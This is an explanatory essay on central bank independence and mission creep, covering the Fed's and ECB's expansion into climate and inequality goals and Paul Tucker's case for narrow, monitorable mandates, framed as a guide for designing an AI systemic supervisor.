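# Mission creep in central bank mandates and how widely to empower independent agencies, including an AI systemic supervisor

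## Central bank mandates, independence and mission creep

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and sets the interest rate on its dealings with commercial banks. Examples include the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB). When a central bank raises its rate, loans across the economy become more expensive, households and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. A cut has the opposite effect. Central banks also lend to banks that run short of cash during a panic, and many of them supervise banks. Since 2008, several have bought government bonds on a very large scale to push down long-term interest rates, a practice called quantitative easing (QE).

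In most rich democracies, central bankers do not take orders from elected politicians. Legislatures gave many of them that freedom in the 1990s so that they could pursue a few goals, chiefly low inflation. Their work has since spread to financial crises, climate change and inequality, and people disagree about whether anyone authorised the spread. The disagreement matters outside central banking because central banks are the leading example of powerful bodies that elected politicians do not direct. Anyone designing an AI systemic supervisor, a proposed public body for risks that arise across many AI systems, agents or developers, has to decide how much of the central bank model to copy.

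### Mandates and two kinds of independence

A mandate is the set of objectives, powers and limits that law gives a public body. An independent agency is a public body that can use its powers without day-to-day direction from elected politicians. Such an agency may or may not choose its own goals. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* (1994), the economists Debelle and Fischer drew the distinction that the field still uses. A central bank has goal independence if it may choose its final aims, for instance by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence if it may choose the means to an aim, such as the level of interest rates.

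All three central banks had instrument independence, but their goals were set in different ways. New Zealand's central bank had no say over its goal because its contract with the government specified the inflation it had to deliver. The Fed had considerable say because its mandate was vague. Germany's Bundesbank had to protect the value of the currency and, where it did not conflict with that duty, support the government's economic programme. Lawyers call this second duty a secondary mandate.

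Central banks still differ in who sets their inflation targets. Persson and Tabellini (2024), in *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, describe how Britain's finance minister writes to the Bank of England every year to set its target, which has stayed at 2 percent. This remit letter can also name other policies for the Bank to support. The Bank must explain itself in a public letter if inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point. The Fed, the ECB and Sweden's Riksbank have a legal duty to pursue price stability but set their own numerical targets, which Persson and Tabellini count as a degree of goal independence. So a bank that in theory chooses only how to pursue its goal may also decide what that goal means in practice.

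### The commitment problem

The standard explanation for why a government gives up control of interest rates is that it cannot otherwise make a believable promise to keep inflation low. If wages and prices depend on the inflation people expect, a burst of unexpected inflation after they have signed their contracts makes labour cheaper in real terms, and firms hire and produce more. Whoever controls monetary policy is therefore tempted to create that burst. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon 2019, a reprint of their 1983 article) showed that such surprises cannot happen systematically once people understand what the policymaker wants, leaving only inflation that is too high.

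A small example makes the logic exact. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expect, and x the amount by which output exceeds its normal level, all in percentage points. Only surprises move output, so x = π − πᵉ. Society dislikes inflation and would like output k points above normal, and its loss is

L = π² + w(x − k)²

where w is the weight on output. Take w = 0.5 and k = 2.

A policymaker who treats expectations as fixed and minimises the loss will choose π = w(πᵉ + k)/(1 + w). If people expect zero inflation, the policymaker chooses inflation of 0.67 points, and output rises by the same amount. But people can work this out too, so they will not expect zero. Expected and actual inflation are equal only when π = wk, which is 1 point here. Inflation at that rate surprises nobody, so output is back at its normal level.

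| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People trust a promise of zero, and the policymaker breaks it | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| People trust the promise, and the policymaker keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| No believable promise | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| People expect 1, and the policymaker delivers 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 4.5 |

The country ends up in the third row but would be better off in the second. Good intentions alone cannot get it there, because a policymaker who delivers zero inflation when the public expects 1 point causes a recession (last row). MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes *Time Inconsistency and the Inflation Bias* (2014) derive the same ranking of the first three rows for a general version of the model. A credible commitment is an arrangement that makes people believe policymakers will keep a policy even when tempted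 to break it. In this example, it reduces the loss by one unit.

Independence is one such arrangement. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested that governments appoint a central banker who cares less about output than society does. If that banker put a weight of 0.1 on output instead of 0.5, inflation would settle at 0.2 points and society's loss would fall to 2.04. But the same banker would react too little when a real shock hit output. Persson and Tabellini, and separately Carl Walsh, later showed that governments could avoid this problem by appointing a banker who shares society's preferences and imposing a penalty proportional to inflation. In the example, a penalty of 2 units per point brings inflation to zero. Under both proposals someone outside the bank sets its goal, and the penalty also requires that someone can measure the result. Debelle and Fischer concluded that none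 of these theories justifies goal independence or works with a fuzzy mandate.

Oddly, somebody in the model wants output above its normal level. MIT OpenCourseWare explains that weak competition may hold normal output down, but adds that competition policy would be the better cure. The theory had convinced the economist Robert Hall, who commented on Debelle and Fischer's paper at the time, that central banks would always inflate. Yet in the early 1990s they were keeping inflation close to zero, and he could not explain why.

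The statistical evidence for central bank independence is favourable but weaker than the theory's reputation suggests. Debelle and Fischer reported that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no loss of growth. The link to inflation disappeared in samples that included poorer countries, and even in rich countries, strong public dislike of inflation may explain both the bank's independence and the low inflation. Independence also did not keep output losses small when central banks brought inflation down. By Debelle and Fischer's figures, Germany lost 3.56 percent of a year's output for each point of inflation removed in 1981–86, while the United States lost 1.83 percent in 1980–84, although the Bundesbank was the more trusted of the two central banks. They took this as a sign that a central bank can be too independent, and that without accountability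 to elected representatives it is likely to worry too much about inflation and too little about recessions.

### Price stability and financial stability

Price stability means low and steady inflation. Statistical offices publish the inflation rate every month, so anyone can compare it with the target and see whether the central bank has missed it, even if the bank has a good excuse.

Financial stability is the financial system's capacity to keep working through shocks, and its legal status varies widely among central banks. The legal scholar Lastra (2024), in *Mission creep, democratic accountability and central bank independence*, notes that it is a statutory objective for the Bank of England, a task the ECB merely contributes to, and only an implied goal for the Fed. In the United States, a separate council handles macroprudential policy, which addresses risks to the whole system rather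 than the soundness of a single firm.

Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz, in Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, explain why outsiders find it harder to judge the Fed on financial stability than on inflation. American law does not state how much stability the public wants, though it could do so by capping the expected frequency of severe crises. Much of the relevant information concerns individual firms and is confidential. Because finance crosses borders, officials also settle much of the policy in private with foreign regulators. The tools are still immature, so nobody can reliably predict how much a given rule will achieve.

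The case for independence still holds despite these problems. Politicians may enjoy an asset boom that pleases voters and donors, and a promise to restrain the next boom is as hard to believe as a promise of low inflation. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz find the commitment argument compelling for both financial stability and price stability. The reason to shield the agency is therefore about as strong as before, but the means of checking on the agency are much weaker.

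### Legitimacy

Legitimacy here means the reason citizens have to accept decisions by people they cannot vote out. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England who wrote the 2018 book *Unelected Power*, used himself as an example in a talk at Chatham House, the London policy institute. He argued that every part of government fails sooner or later. When ministers fail, voters can vote them out and keep their faith in the system, but they could not do the same to him.

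Tucker rejects the usual defence of central bank independence, that central bankers know more, because experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. Britain ran monetary policy this way for several years before 1997. The case for independence rests instead on the difficulty a minister has in binding himself to a policy. In the example above, citizens who accept an independent bank get a point less inflation and, on average, give up no output, so even somebody who dislikes the governor has a reason to accept it. Tucker does not think commitment is enough by itself, since commitment problems occur throughout government and few people would hand all of it to officials. He would keep large choices about distribution and values with elected politicians, and he builds a set of principles for delegation on that basis.

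A reason of this kind applies to a particular task. It explains why officials may set interest rates against a government's wishes, but not obviously why the same officials should decide which industries deserve cheaper credit. Lastra makes the same point about bank supervision, a much more conventional activity. Economists built the case for independence around price stability, she argues, so anyone who wants to extend it to other functions has to re-examine its basis. She also warns that a central bank that oversteps its mandate, or seems to, may lose the public trust on which its control of inflation depends.

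### How mandates grow, and when it is creep

Elected politicians sometimes add goals to a central bank's mandate. After the 2008 crisis Parliament gave the Bank of England wide regulatory powers, and ministers have since used remit letters to point it towards climate policy. But in the Mercatus Center interview *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power*, Tucker recalled that he and his colleagues turned down some of the powers they were offered, partly because they believed a bank with too much power would eventually end up with less than it started with. In theory, though, an added goal can help. Persson and Tabellini argue that a central bank will buy too many bonds if it ignores part of the damage its purchases may do to financial stability, and they think the simplest remedy is to write financial stability into its mandate.

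An agency's mandate can also expand without any action by politicians, when the agency reinterprets a goal it already has. In 2020 the Fed described the "maximum employment" in its statute as a broad-based and inclusive goal. Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011, objected in his lecture *Commanding Heights* (Warsh, 2025) that the new wording was either a political gesture that changed nothing or a change on which Congress should have had a say. His view carries more weight now than it did then, because by August 2026 he was the Fed's chairman (Fortune, 2026).

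The remaining route to mission creep is the continued use of an emergency power after the emergency ends. Warsh supported QE in the crisis of 2008. He opposed the second round in 2010, when he thought the danger had passed, and resigned soon afterwards. By the time of his lecture, the Fed's balance sheet was about $7 trillion, nearly ten times its size when he joined. Legality is seldom the issue here. Tucker told the Mercatus Center that the Bank of England found during the crisis that it already had the legal power to do QE, and that he was struck by how far it needed to use that power.

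Mission creep is the growth of a body's work beyond what its mandate was understood to cover when it was granted. Under this definition, a goal that the legislature adds is a new mandate, and mission creep occurs only when a body reinterprets its existing mandate or keeps emergency powers after the emergency ends. Warsh mainly criticizes these two practices and the Fed's work on climate. Mingardi (2025), in *Central Banks' Dangerous Mission Creep*, takes up his argument and adds that problems such as climate change and inclusion have no neutral technical answer. Lastra uses the term more broadly, to include growth authorized by law as well as growth in practice. She wants accountability to increase in proportion to the new powers, while Warsh wants the central bank to have a narrower role.

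Others dispute that the Fed exceeded its mandate. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Kevin Warsh's Confirmation Hearing Revealed About the Future of the Fed*, the Fed's climate work consisted largely of checking how banks price climate risk in their lending, which is a bank supervisor's job. Congress gave the Fed its consumer-protection role, so critics of that role should ask Congress to change the law. The historian Tooze, in *Chartbook 444*, traces Warsh's critique to the American right's campaign against the administrative state more than to the 1990s case for independence. He may be right about the motive, but that does not settle whether the Fed exceeded its mandate.

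Whether the Fed's work on financial stability counts as mission creep depends on the baseline. Money and Banking's *A Primer on Central Bank Independence* (2015) points out that the Fed's original purpose was to prevent panics. The central bank with the single narrow task of fighting inflation is largely a creation of the 1990s. Financial stability work looks like an expansion from that baseline, but if the baseline is 1913, it is the oldest part of the Fed's job, and the dispute is over how long emergency tools may stay in use after a panic ends.

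## How climate, inequality and other goals entered central banking

Congress has given the Fed three monetary policy goals: maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Officials call the first two the dual mandate. The wording dates from 1977, and Congress did not amend it when the Fed began buying huge quantities of bonds, changed how it described its employment goal or took up climate change. For each step, the Fed relied on an existing power or its own interpretation of a goal. The ECB had more scope to take up other goals because its secondary mandate extends well beyond inflation.

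### The Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve Act allows the Fed to buy and sell government bonds in the open market. Before 2008, the Fed used this power mostly to adjust short-term interest rates slightly. During the financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, it used the same power to calm markets and to stimulate the economy once its main interest rate was close to zero. According to Reuters' *Fed's policy committee to weigh balance sheet issues early next year* (2026), the Fed's holdings grew from under $1 trillion before the crisis to about $9 trillion in the summer of 2022. The Fed then let many bonds mature without replacing them, and by October 2026 its holdings had fallen to about $6.8 trillion.

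The Fed cannot easily shrink its bond holdings much further, because what began as crisis relief is now part of how it routinely sets interest rates. When the Fed buys a bond, it pays by adding money to a commercial bank's account at the Fed, and these deposits are called reserves. Before 2008 reserves were scarce, and the Fed moved interest rates by slightly changing their supply. Banks now hold so many reserves that the Fed steers rates mainly by paying interest on them, a power that Congress brought into force in October 2008. This method works only while reserves stay plentiful. If the Fed shed too many bonds, reserves would run short and overnight interest rates could jump. Reuters explains that to shrink its holdings much further, the Fed would have to change how it controls short-term rates, and regulators would have to let banks keep less emergency cash, which some people think would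 make the banking system riskier.

The "broad-based and inclusive" employment goal dates from August 2020, when Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, presented a new policy framework. The Fed could make this change itself because the law does not define maximum employment. According to Warsh, people took the phrase to mean that the Fed would accept higher inflation to raise employment among certain groups. The Fed sets one interest rate for the whole economy and cannot direct jobs to particular groups, but it could keep rates low for longer so that a tight labour market would help the people employers usually hire last.

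Some members of Congress wanted to revise the Fed's statutory goals. *Central Banking Research Is Increasingly Directed to Environment, Inequality, Gender, and Race* (Șimandan and Păun, 2026) mentions their bill, the Federal Reserve Racial and Economic Equity Act. The bill failed, so the Fed's concern with inequality never gained its own statutory basis.

The Fed's climate work relied on its authority to supervise banks. In December 2020 it also joined the Network of Central Banks and Supervisors for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), which eight authorities had founded three years earlier. Members share methods for managing climate-related financial risks. Membership is voluntary, and the network has no power over members' policies. In October 2021 the Fed described itself, in a statement that Warsh quotes, as active and often leading in climate-related work. But according to the NGFS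 (2025), the Fed was the 96th member to join, never sat on the steering committee and led none of the workstreams.

The Fed left the network on 17 January 2025, days before Donald Trump took office (AFP, *US Fed withdraws from global climate change initiative*, 2025). Its board voted 5–0 to leave, with two governors abstaining (Yung, *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium*). The Federal Reserve (2025) said the network's work had spread to issues outside the board's statutory mandate. That may be a fair description of the network, but the wording of the statute was the same when the Fed joined in 2020 as when it left, while the politics around it had changed a good deal. Powell told a House committee in 2025 that he would not call climate change a current threat to financial stability, though it might become one.

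Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chairman in May 2026, had promised a narrower institution at his confirmation hearing in April. He wrote in his prepared testimony that the Fed "must stay in its lane" and that it most endangers its independence when it strays into fiscal and social policy (Washington Examiner, *Kevin Warsh pledges to uphold Fed independence in prepared testimony*).

In his first months, Warsh mostly reviewed the Fed's policies rather than reversing them. At the policy committee's June meeting, he appointed five task forces, on inflation, communications, economic data, productivity and jobs, and the balance sheet, and the committee reaffirmed that it would keep reserves ample. Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026) reported that the Fed also kept buying short-term government debt to maintain control of interest rates. These purchases add to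 its holdings. In August, Warsh (2026), in *In Our Time*, called the 2 percent inflation objective "a firm, fixed target" and accepted that the Fed is also responsible for maximum employment. He wanted the Fed to use unconventional stimulus sparingly, if at all, outside genuine crises. He also set out to curb forward guidance, the practice of signalling future interest rate decisions. The Fed made this practice routine during the 2008 crisis, and he thinks it has outlasted its purpose.

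In September the Fed raised interest rates for the first time since 2023. According to Ferguson (2026), in *Can Kevin Warsh Change the Federal Reserve?*, the vote was unanimous, and President Trump, who had nominated Warsh, immediately demanded lower rates. Warsh explained that inflation had run above target for more than five years and was therefore the committee's predominant concern (Warsh, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*). The Fed kept its policy of ample reserves. At the end of October, Warsh expected the balance sheet task force to send its recommendations to the policy committee early in 2027. Five months into his term, the Fed described its job differently and planned to review how it does that job, but it still owned about as many bonds as before.

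### The European Central Bank

The EU treaties make price stability the ECB's primary objective. Where this does not compromise price stability, the ECB must also support the general economic policies in the Union to contribute to the Union's objectives. Article 3 of the Treaty on European Union lists those objectives, which include balanced growth, full employment, social progress, equality between women and men, and a high level of environmental protection. The treaties do not rank these other objectives against one another.

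For years this secondary mandate had little visible effect on how the ECB ran monetary policy. That changed with the strategy review it completed in July 2021. The ECB replaced its aim of inflation "below, but close to" 2 percent with a target of 2 percent, and it published a plan to bring climate change into its economic models, corporate bond purchases and collateral rules. Neither change needed the approval of the European Parliament or national governments.

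Bond purchases came first. The ECB's statute allows it to buy marketable debt, and since 2016 it had bought company bonds broadly in proportion to what was on the market. Firms with high emissions, such as utilities, issue a lot of bonds, so they made up a large part of what it bought. From October 2022 the ECB tilted its purchases towards companies with lower emissions, more ambitious plans to cut them and better climate disclosures. It said it wanted to reduce the climate-related financial risk on its own balance sheet and, under its secondary mandate, to support the economy's green transition.

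The tilt affected bond purchases only briefly. When it began, the ECB was no longer adding to its holdings and was only reinvesting the money from maturing bonds. It stopped those reinvestments in July 2023 for its main programme and at the end of 2024 for its pandemic programme, leaving no regular purchases to which the climate criteria could apply.

Collateral has since become the more important channel. Commercial banks that borrow from the ECB have to pledge assets, which the ECB can sell if a bank does not repay. Because those assets may lose value before a sale, the ECB lends less than their market price, and the difference is called a haircut. On 15 June 2026 it added a climate factor, which reduces the value of some company bonds further. Two of its specialists, Broeders and Gybas (2026), in *Climate factors*, set out the calculation:

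loan = market value × (1 − haircut) × climate factor

Before the climate factor, a €100 bond with a 10% haircut could back a loan of €90. The climate factor further reduces the value that remains after the haircut. The ECB has capped this reduction at 5%, a factor of 0.95, so the smallest loan against this bond is 100 × 0.90 × 0.95 = €85.50. Adding 5 points to the haircut instead would lower the loan slightly more, to €85. With the factor of 0.978 that Broeders and Gybas use in their example, the loan is €88.

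To find the factor, the ECB first gives each bond an uncertainty score by multiplying three numbers. The first is the loss that a sudden shift to a low-carbon economy would cause in the issuer's industry, according to the ECB's climate stress test. The second measures the issuer's own exposure, based on its emissions, its targets for cutting them and the quality of its disclosures. The third is the square root of the time left until the bond matures, so a ten-year bond scores twice as high as an otherwise identical bond with two and a half years to run. The ECB then converts the scores into factors within a narrow range, so a bond with twice the score does not lose twice the value. Utilities, materials and transport companies tend to face the largest reductions, and software companies some of the smallest.

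The ECB justifies the factor purely as protection against losses. Its statute requires it to lend against adequate collateral, and Broeders and Gybas argue that ordinary haircuts may be too small because the ECB calculates them from past prices, which reflect few climate shocks. This reasoning does not depend on the secondary mandate, so a central bank with no environmental duty could make the same argument if it believed the risk was real and market prices did not already reflect it. The bond tilt, by contrast, was also explicitly intended to help the green transition.

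The practical effect is small so far. Bonds of non-financial companies make up less than 2% of the collateral that banks pledge, according to the news site Green Central Banking's *ECB expands its climate factor to shield the EU from climate-related shocks* (2026), and banks are currently not borrowing much from the ECB. But the scope is growing. In July 2026 the ECB decided to apply climate factors to bank loans to companies as well, by the end of 2027 at the earliest (ECB, 2026). It will update the factors every year but will not publish those for individual loans, so outsiders cannot check how it treats a given borrower. Two months earlier, *Climate and collateral* (2026), from the research centre CETEx, had argued for extending the factors to company loans, asset-backed securities, covered bank bonds and government bonds, of which the ECB's July decision covers only the first. The Bank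 of England planned similar haircut add-ons from 31 October 2026, according to CETEx's *Climate-related risks and the future of collateral frameworks*.

### How common such clauses are

In *Central bank mandates, sustainability objectives and the promotion of green finance*, Dikau and Volz (2021) examined the legal objectives of 135 central banks. They took most of these from the April 2017 version of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) database of central bank laws.

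| What the law contains | Central banks | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit aim of sustainable growth or development | 16 | 12% | South Africa, Malaysia |
| A duty to support government policy, but no such aim | 54 | 40% | ECB, Bank of England |
| Neither | 65 | 48% | Fed, Bank of Japan |

In almost every case in the first two rows, the extra objective ranks below the bank's primary one, which is usually price stability. Few of these laws mention inequality, though Israel's lists reducing social gaps among the government policies that its central bank should support.

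The figure of 52 percent for central banks with either kind of clause is easy to misread. Twenty of the 54 banks in the second row are the ECB and the 19 national central banks then in the euro area, which share a single monetary policy. A duty to support government policy covers climate only if the government has a climate policy. Dikau and Volz acknowledge that lawmakers wrote most of the mandates in the first row before climate change was a major political issue, and that in developing countries "sustainable" growth originally referred to broad economic development. Sorting the banks also required judgement. Under South Korean law, the central bank must act in harmony with the government's economic policy where price stability allows, yet Korea is in the third group.

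Dikau and Volz found 33 central banks that had begun green activities although their mandates mentioned neither sustainability nor support for government policy. Eight of the 33 are among the nine banks that the study added to the IMF's list because they had green policies. The activities vary widely. For the Fed and the central banks of Armenia and Uruguay, the study lists only membership of the NGFS. Bangladesh's central bank has refinanced green loans since 2009, and China's began in 2018 to accept certain green loans as collateral for its own lending. Both policies steer credit towards chosen activities far more directly than the ECB's climate factor does.

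The wording of a central bank's mandate is a poor guide to how far the bank has gone in pursuing goals such as climate. Some of the boldest measures do have a basis in the bank's law. Fiji's central bank, whose law refers to balanced and sustainable growth, required banks in 2012 to put 2 percent of their deposits into renewable energy. The Bank of Japan had a less obvious basis for the facility it set up in 2021, which lends cheaply to banks that finance climate projects. Its law gives it the objective of price stability, "thereby contributing to the sound development of the national economy", and Șimandan and Păun report that supporters of the scheme treat sustainability as part of sound development.

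### What researchers study

Research has moved in the same direction as policy. Șimandan and Păun, who are critical of the trend, published a count of this research in Econ Journal Watch in March 2026. They searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for works with "central bank" or "monetary policy" in the title or keywords. They kept those that also had terms there for the environment, inequality, gender, or race and inclusion, and removed irrelevant results by hand. This left 1,308 documents, about 5.4 percent of the 24,153 on central banking since 2000.

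Most of the growth is recent. The database had 12 such documents for 2007, 68 for 2020 and 273 for 2025. Central banking research as a whole grew to 3.9 times its 2007 level over this period, while work on these topics grew to almost 23 times and made up 12.7 percent of central banking publications in 2025. The environment contributed the most. Its share of all central banking research rose from 1.0 percent in 2014 to 8.1 percent in 2025, while the share for inequality rose from 1.2 to 3.6 percent. The shares for gender and race remained small. The most prestigious journals have been slower to publish on these subjects. The count includes only 27 articles from the *Journal of Monetary Economics* and the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* combined, six of them from the peak year of 2024.

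These figures describe what people write about central banks rather than what central banks do. Only 205 of the 1,308 documents, or 15.7 percent, had an author from a central bank or an international financial institution, a category that includes the World Bank and development banks. The ECB appeared most often, with 23 mentions. Șimandan and Păun conclude that the trend belongs to the wider research community and is not simply the product of central banks promoting their own agenda.

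The count also includes both papers that favour a wider role for central banks and papers that oppose it. The article reporting the count would itself qualify, because its title contains enough of the search terms. A search of this kind is also a poor measure of quality or influence. In a separate search of books and journals devoted to central banking, 143 of the 255 documents were entries in one encyclopedia.

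Șimandan and Păun also looked for signs that researchers worry about legal authority. Only 21 documents had a term such as "mandate" in their titles or keywords, and "legitimacy" appeared as a keyword four times. They take this as evidence that researchers neglect the question, but it is weak evidence because the search did not cover abstracts or full texts, and a paper can discuss legitimacy at length without listing it as a keyword.

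## The case for narrow, monitorable objectives

Paul Tucker's *Unelected Power* is the most developed defence of narrow mandates. Tucker argues that an agency shielded from politics needs a monitorable objective, meaning one stated so that legislators and the public can tell whether the agency is meeting it. He also wants such an agency to have as few functions as possible.

### From commitment to a checkable goal

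Expertise justifies only giving advice, as Tucker repeats in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, his summary of the book in The Regulatory Review. Anyone who wants experts to make the decisions therefore has to give a further reason.

Tucker (2018) also defines "independent" strictly in *Unelected Power*, his slides for a lecture at Columbia University. He requires that an agency control its own policy instruments, that its policymakers have job security, and that it not need politicians to approve its budget every year. The Fed meets all three conditions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock and bond markets, does not meet the third, because Congress sets its budget annually.

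The further reason for independence is credible commitment. In Tucker's broad view, a government may be unable to keep a promise because voters or lobbyists press it to break the promise, or because it is likely to change its mind. For money he adds a constitutional argument. Surprise inflation works like a tax, and in a democracy taxes need a legislature's consent, so a president or prime minister should not control the money supply. This argument does little to justify independence for agencies that do not issue money, so they have to rely on the commitment argument alone.

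The economist Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that the models of central bank independence from the 1980s and 1990s moved the commitment problem rather than solving it. In those models, a government appoints a banker who dislikes inflation, or penalises one who lets it rise. But a government that wants a boom can appoint a friend who only looks stern, or decline to impose the penalty. Tucker (2022), in *Fiscal, Monetary and Macroprudential Regimes*, accepts McCallum's point and asks what would hold a central banker to the task.

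Tucker's answer is, more or less, that technocrats care about their reputation. He takes it from the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, who contrast a politician seeking re-election with a technocrat who wants esteem for delivering on a mandate. Esteem comes from fellow specialists and from the wider public, and a central banker who cares about both will put up with some unpopularity to keep inflation down. Tucker admits that delegation will fail in a country where prestige comes only from wealth or closeness to the ruler.

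Esteem disciplines officials only if other people can see whether they have succeeded. With a vague goal, officials can declare success themselves. When Tucker gave this account in June 2022, inflation was far above 2 percent in many countries and central bankers were taking the blame personally. He saw this personal blame as an advantage of a numerical target.

Even clear goals would not be enough if there were many of them. Tucker imagines a central banker with a public reputation for fighting climate change and inequality. If inflation rises, that person may not much mind the contempt of monetary economists, because other people's admiration makes up for it. The same could be true of a central banker whose political friends mainly want lax regulation. Tucker concludes that an independent central bank's functions must be as narrow as possible. But this is a thought experiment, and its prediction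 about behaviour needs evidence.

Politicians have their own reasons to widen a mandate. Tucker describes a minister and a central banker who meet after a bad economic shock and agree to share the work of stimulating the economy. After the central banker leaves, the minister's advisers list the colleagues, donors and party members the minister would have to win over, and point out that if the minister does nothing, the central bank's mandate will oblige it to do more. So the minister waits. Tucker thinks this happened throughout the 2010s, and that politicians who get used to it will then ask the central bank to steer credit towards good causes. Eventually the bank has so much power that any decent official feels bound to consult politicians about using it, and the bank loses its independence without anyone having voted to end it.

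### Whether to delegate

Tucker turns the argument into seven conditions, which Money and Banking reprints from the book. A legislature should hand a task to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if:

1. It can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost. Nobody campaigns for more financial crises, whereas voters are deeply divided over environmental policy.
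3. The government has trouble committing itself to a settled policy.
4. The agency's instruments are likely to work, and there are experts outside the agency who can judge it.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, about society's values, or about the distribution of political power.
6. Legislative committees can oversee the agency's performance and, separately, ask whether the whole arrangement is working.
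7. Society can offer officials enough esteem to hold them to the goal.

The fifth condition keeps the third from covering most of government. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Fed, once suggested giving other areas of policy to bodies like the Fed.

The conditions can also support more independence. Tucker sees a missed chance to govern better when politicians control a task that meets all seven. If an independent agency falls short but could meet the conditions with a better statute, the legislature should rewrite the statute. Only a task that cannot meet them should go back to politicians.

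Tucker presents his principles as both necessary and sufficient. Van 't Klooster (2019), in a review of *Unelected Power*, counts between 17 and more than 40 separate requirements once the sub-conditions are included, and finds it implausible that missing one would make an agency illegitimate. He would treat them only as sufficient, because Tucker mostly shows that an agency meeting all of them escapes the usual democratic objections. The American Interest's *Unelected Power*, another review, reads them as best practice for legislators who are going to delegate anyway.

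Both reviews are right that Tucker's full list of requirements is too demanding to be a test of legitimacy, but some of the requirements matter more to his argument than others. He could drop his rule against ruinous fines and lose very little, but he needs the monitorable goal to explain why a shielded official keeps the promise.

### How to delegate

Once a task qualifies, five design precepts govern how the agency is set up. First, legislators set out its purpose, objectives and powers, and the limits of those powers, in statute. The public must be able to understand and monitor the objective, which is why Tucker prefers inflation targets. Specialists may prefer a target for the overall level of prices or for total national income, but the public would have to take their word for why a revision did not matter. The agency may restrict individual freedom only as far as its purpose requires,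 and it may not create crimes. In return, its policymakers get secure jobs and a budget that politicians do not reopen every year.

Under the second precept, a committee of equals should decide by vote. Members should serve long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to fill the committee with allies. A precise goal helps here too, because a politician gains less from choosing members whose goal the law has already set.

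The third precept is that the agency must publish principles for how it will use its discretion. Tucker cites central banks' approach to emergency lending before 2008 as an example of getting this wrong. The fourth precept is transparency. Legislators need enough information to judge the officials and, separately, the law they work under, because a central bank could pursue a badly chosen target very well.

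The fifth precept, on emergencies, bears most directly on mission creep. An agency sometimes discovers that it may lawfully do something nobody imagined when the law passed, as the Bank of England did with QE. Tucker thinks it should try to consult elected representatives before acting, and that the ECB should have done so. Only the legislature, or ministers acting under powers it has given them, may extend the agency's powers, and no extension may conflict with the agency's core purpose. These rules control the start of an emergency measure more tightly than its end, though Warsh's complaint about QE is mainly about the end.

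### Ranked objectives

If an agency has several objectives, Tucker wants them ranked, so that the agency pursues a lower one only once it has secured the higher one. For central banks, he proposes steadying economic activity as long as people expect inflation to stay on target. That would let a bank tolerate a brief jump in oil prices without causing a recession, but not accept lasting inflation to raise employment.

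An invented example shows why the ranking matters. Suppose the law requires a central bank first to keep expected inflation within half a point of 2 percent, and then to keep unemployment as low as it can. The bank can choose among three policies. The last three columns show each policy's score, which is a weighted sum of its unemployment rate and its distance from 2 percent inflation. Each column uses different weights, and a lower score is better.

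| Policy | Expected inflation (%) | Unemployment (%) | Equal weights | Inflation counts double | Unemployment counts 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 8.25 |
| B | 2.3 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| C | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

Under the ranking, the bank has to reject C, however good it is for jobs, and then choose B over A because B has lower unemployment. Anyone with the forecasts can check the decision. Without the ranking, the bank picks its own weights. B is best if the two goals count equally, A if inflation counts double, and C if unemployment counts one and a half times as much as inflation. The bank could defend any of the three, so outsiders have no standard for judging its choice wrong.

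A politician could also change the result by appointing someone who weighs the objectives differently. Tucker saw this happening at the SEC, which must protect investors, keep markets fair and efficient, and help companies raise capital. The law does not rank these aims, and in 2018 he observed that the Trump administration's choice of chairman planned to shift the emphasis to raising capital, which required no change in the law.

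The bank's choice in the example depends on the half-point band. If expected inflation had to be exactly 2 percent before jobs counted at all, the bank would have to choose A. Legislators who rank objectives therefore also have to define when the higher one is secure, and that definition determines how much the lower one can influence decisions.

### Agencies with several missions

Ranking works for goals that one committee pursues with the same tools, but an agency with different jobs needs more separation. Tucker would allow several missions only if they are intrinsically connected, if each meets the seven conditions on its own, and if combining them in one agency brings materially better results. Each mission then needs its own objectives, limits and policy committee. Most members should sit on only one committee, while a few sit on all of them to share information. Tucker warns that officials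 otherwise tend to favour the most visible job, and cites the Fed under Alan Greenspan as an example.

Tucker thinks monetary policy and emergency lending pass the test. Most of the money people use is commercial bank deposits, which serve as money only because people can exchange them for central bank money. In a panic the central bank has to lend to banks, so it needs to know which of them are sound. By 2007 the Bank of England had lost influence over supervision and had to find this out from scratch. Tucker thinks a central bank need not supervise banks itself if information flows freely between it and a separate supervisor, but in Britain information did not flow freely.

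Climate policy as a mission of its own would fail, because voters have not settled what they want and the choices heavily affect who gains and who loses. The ECB's climate factor for collateral is harder to classify. If it only protects the ECB against losses, it is part of the existing job of lending safely. If the ECB sets it higher than the risk justifies in order to penalize polluters, it is a second mission without a mandate. Outsiders need to see how the ECB calculates the factor to tell which it is doing.

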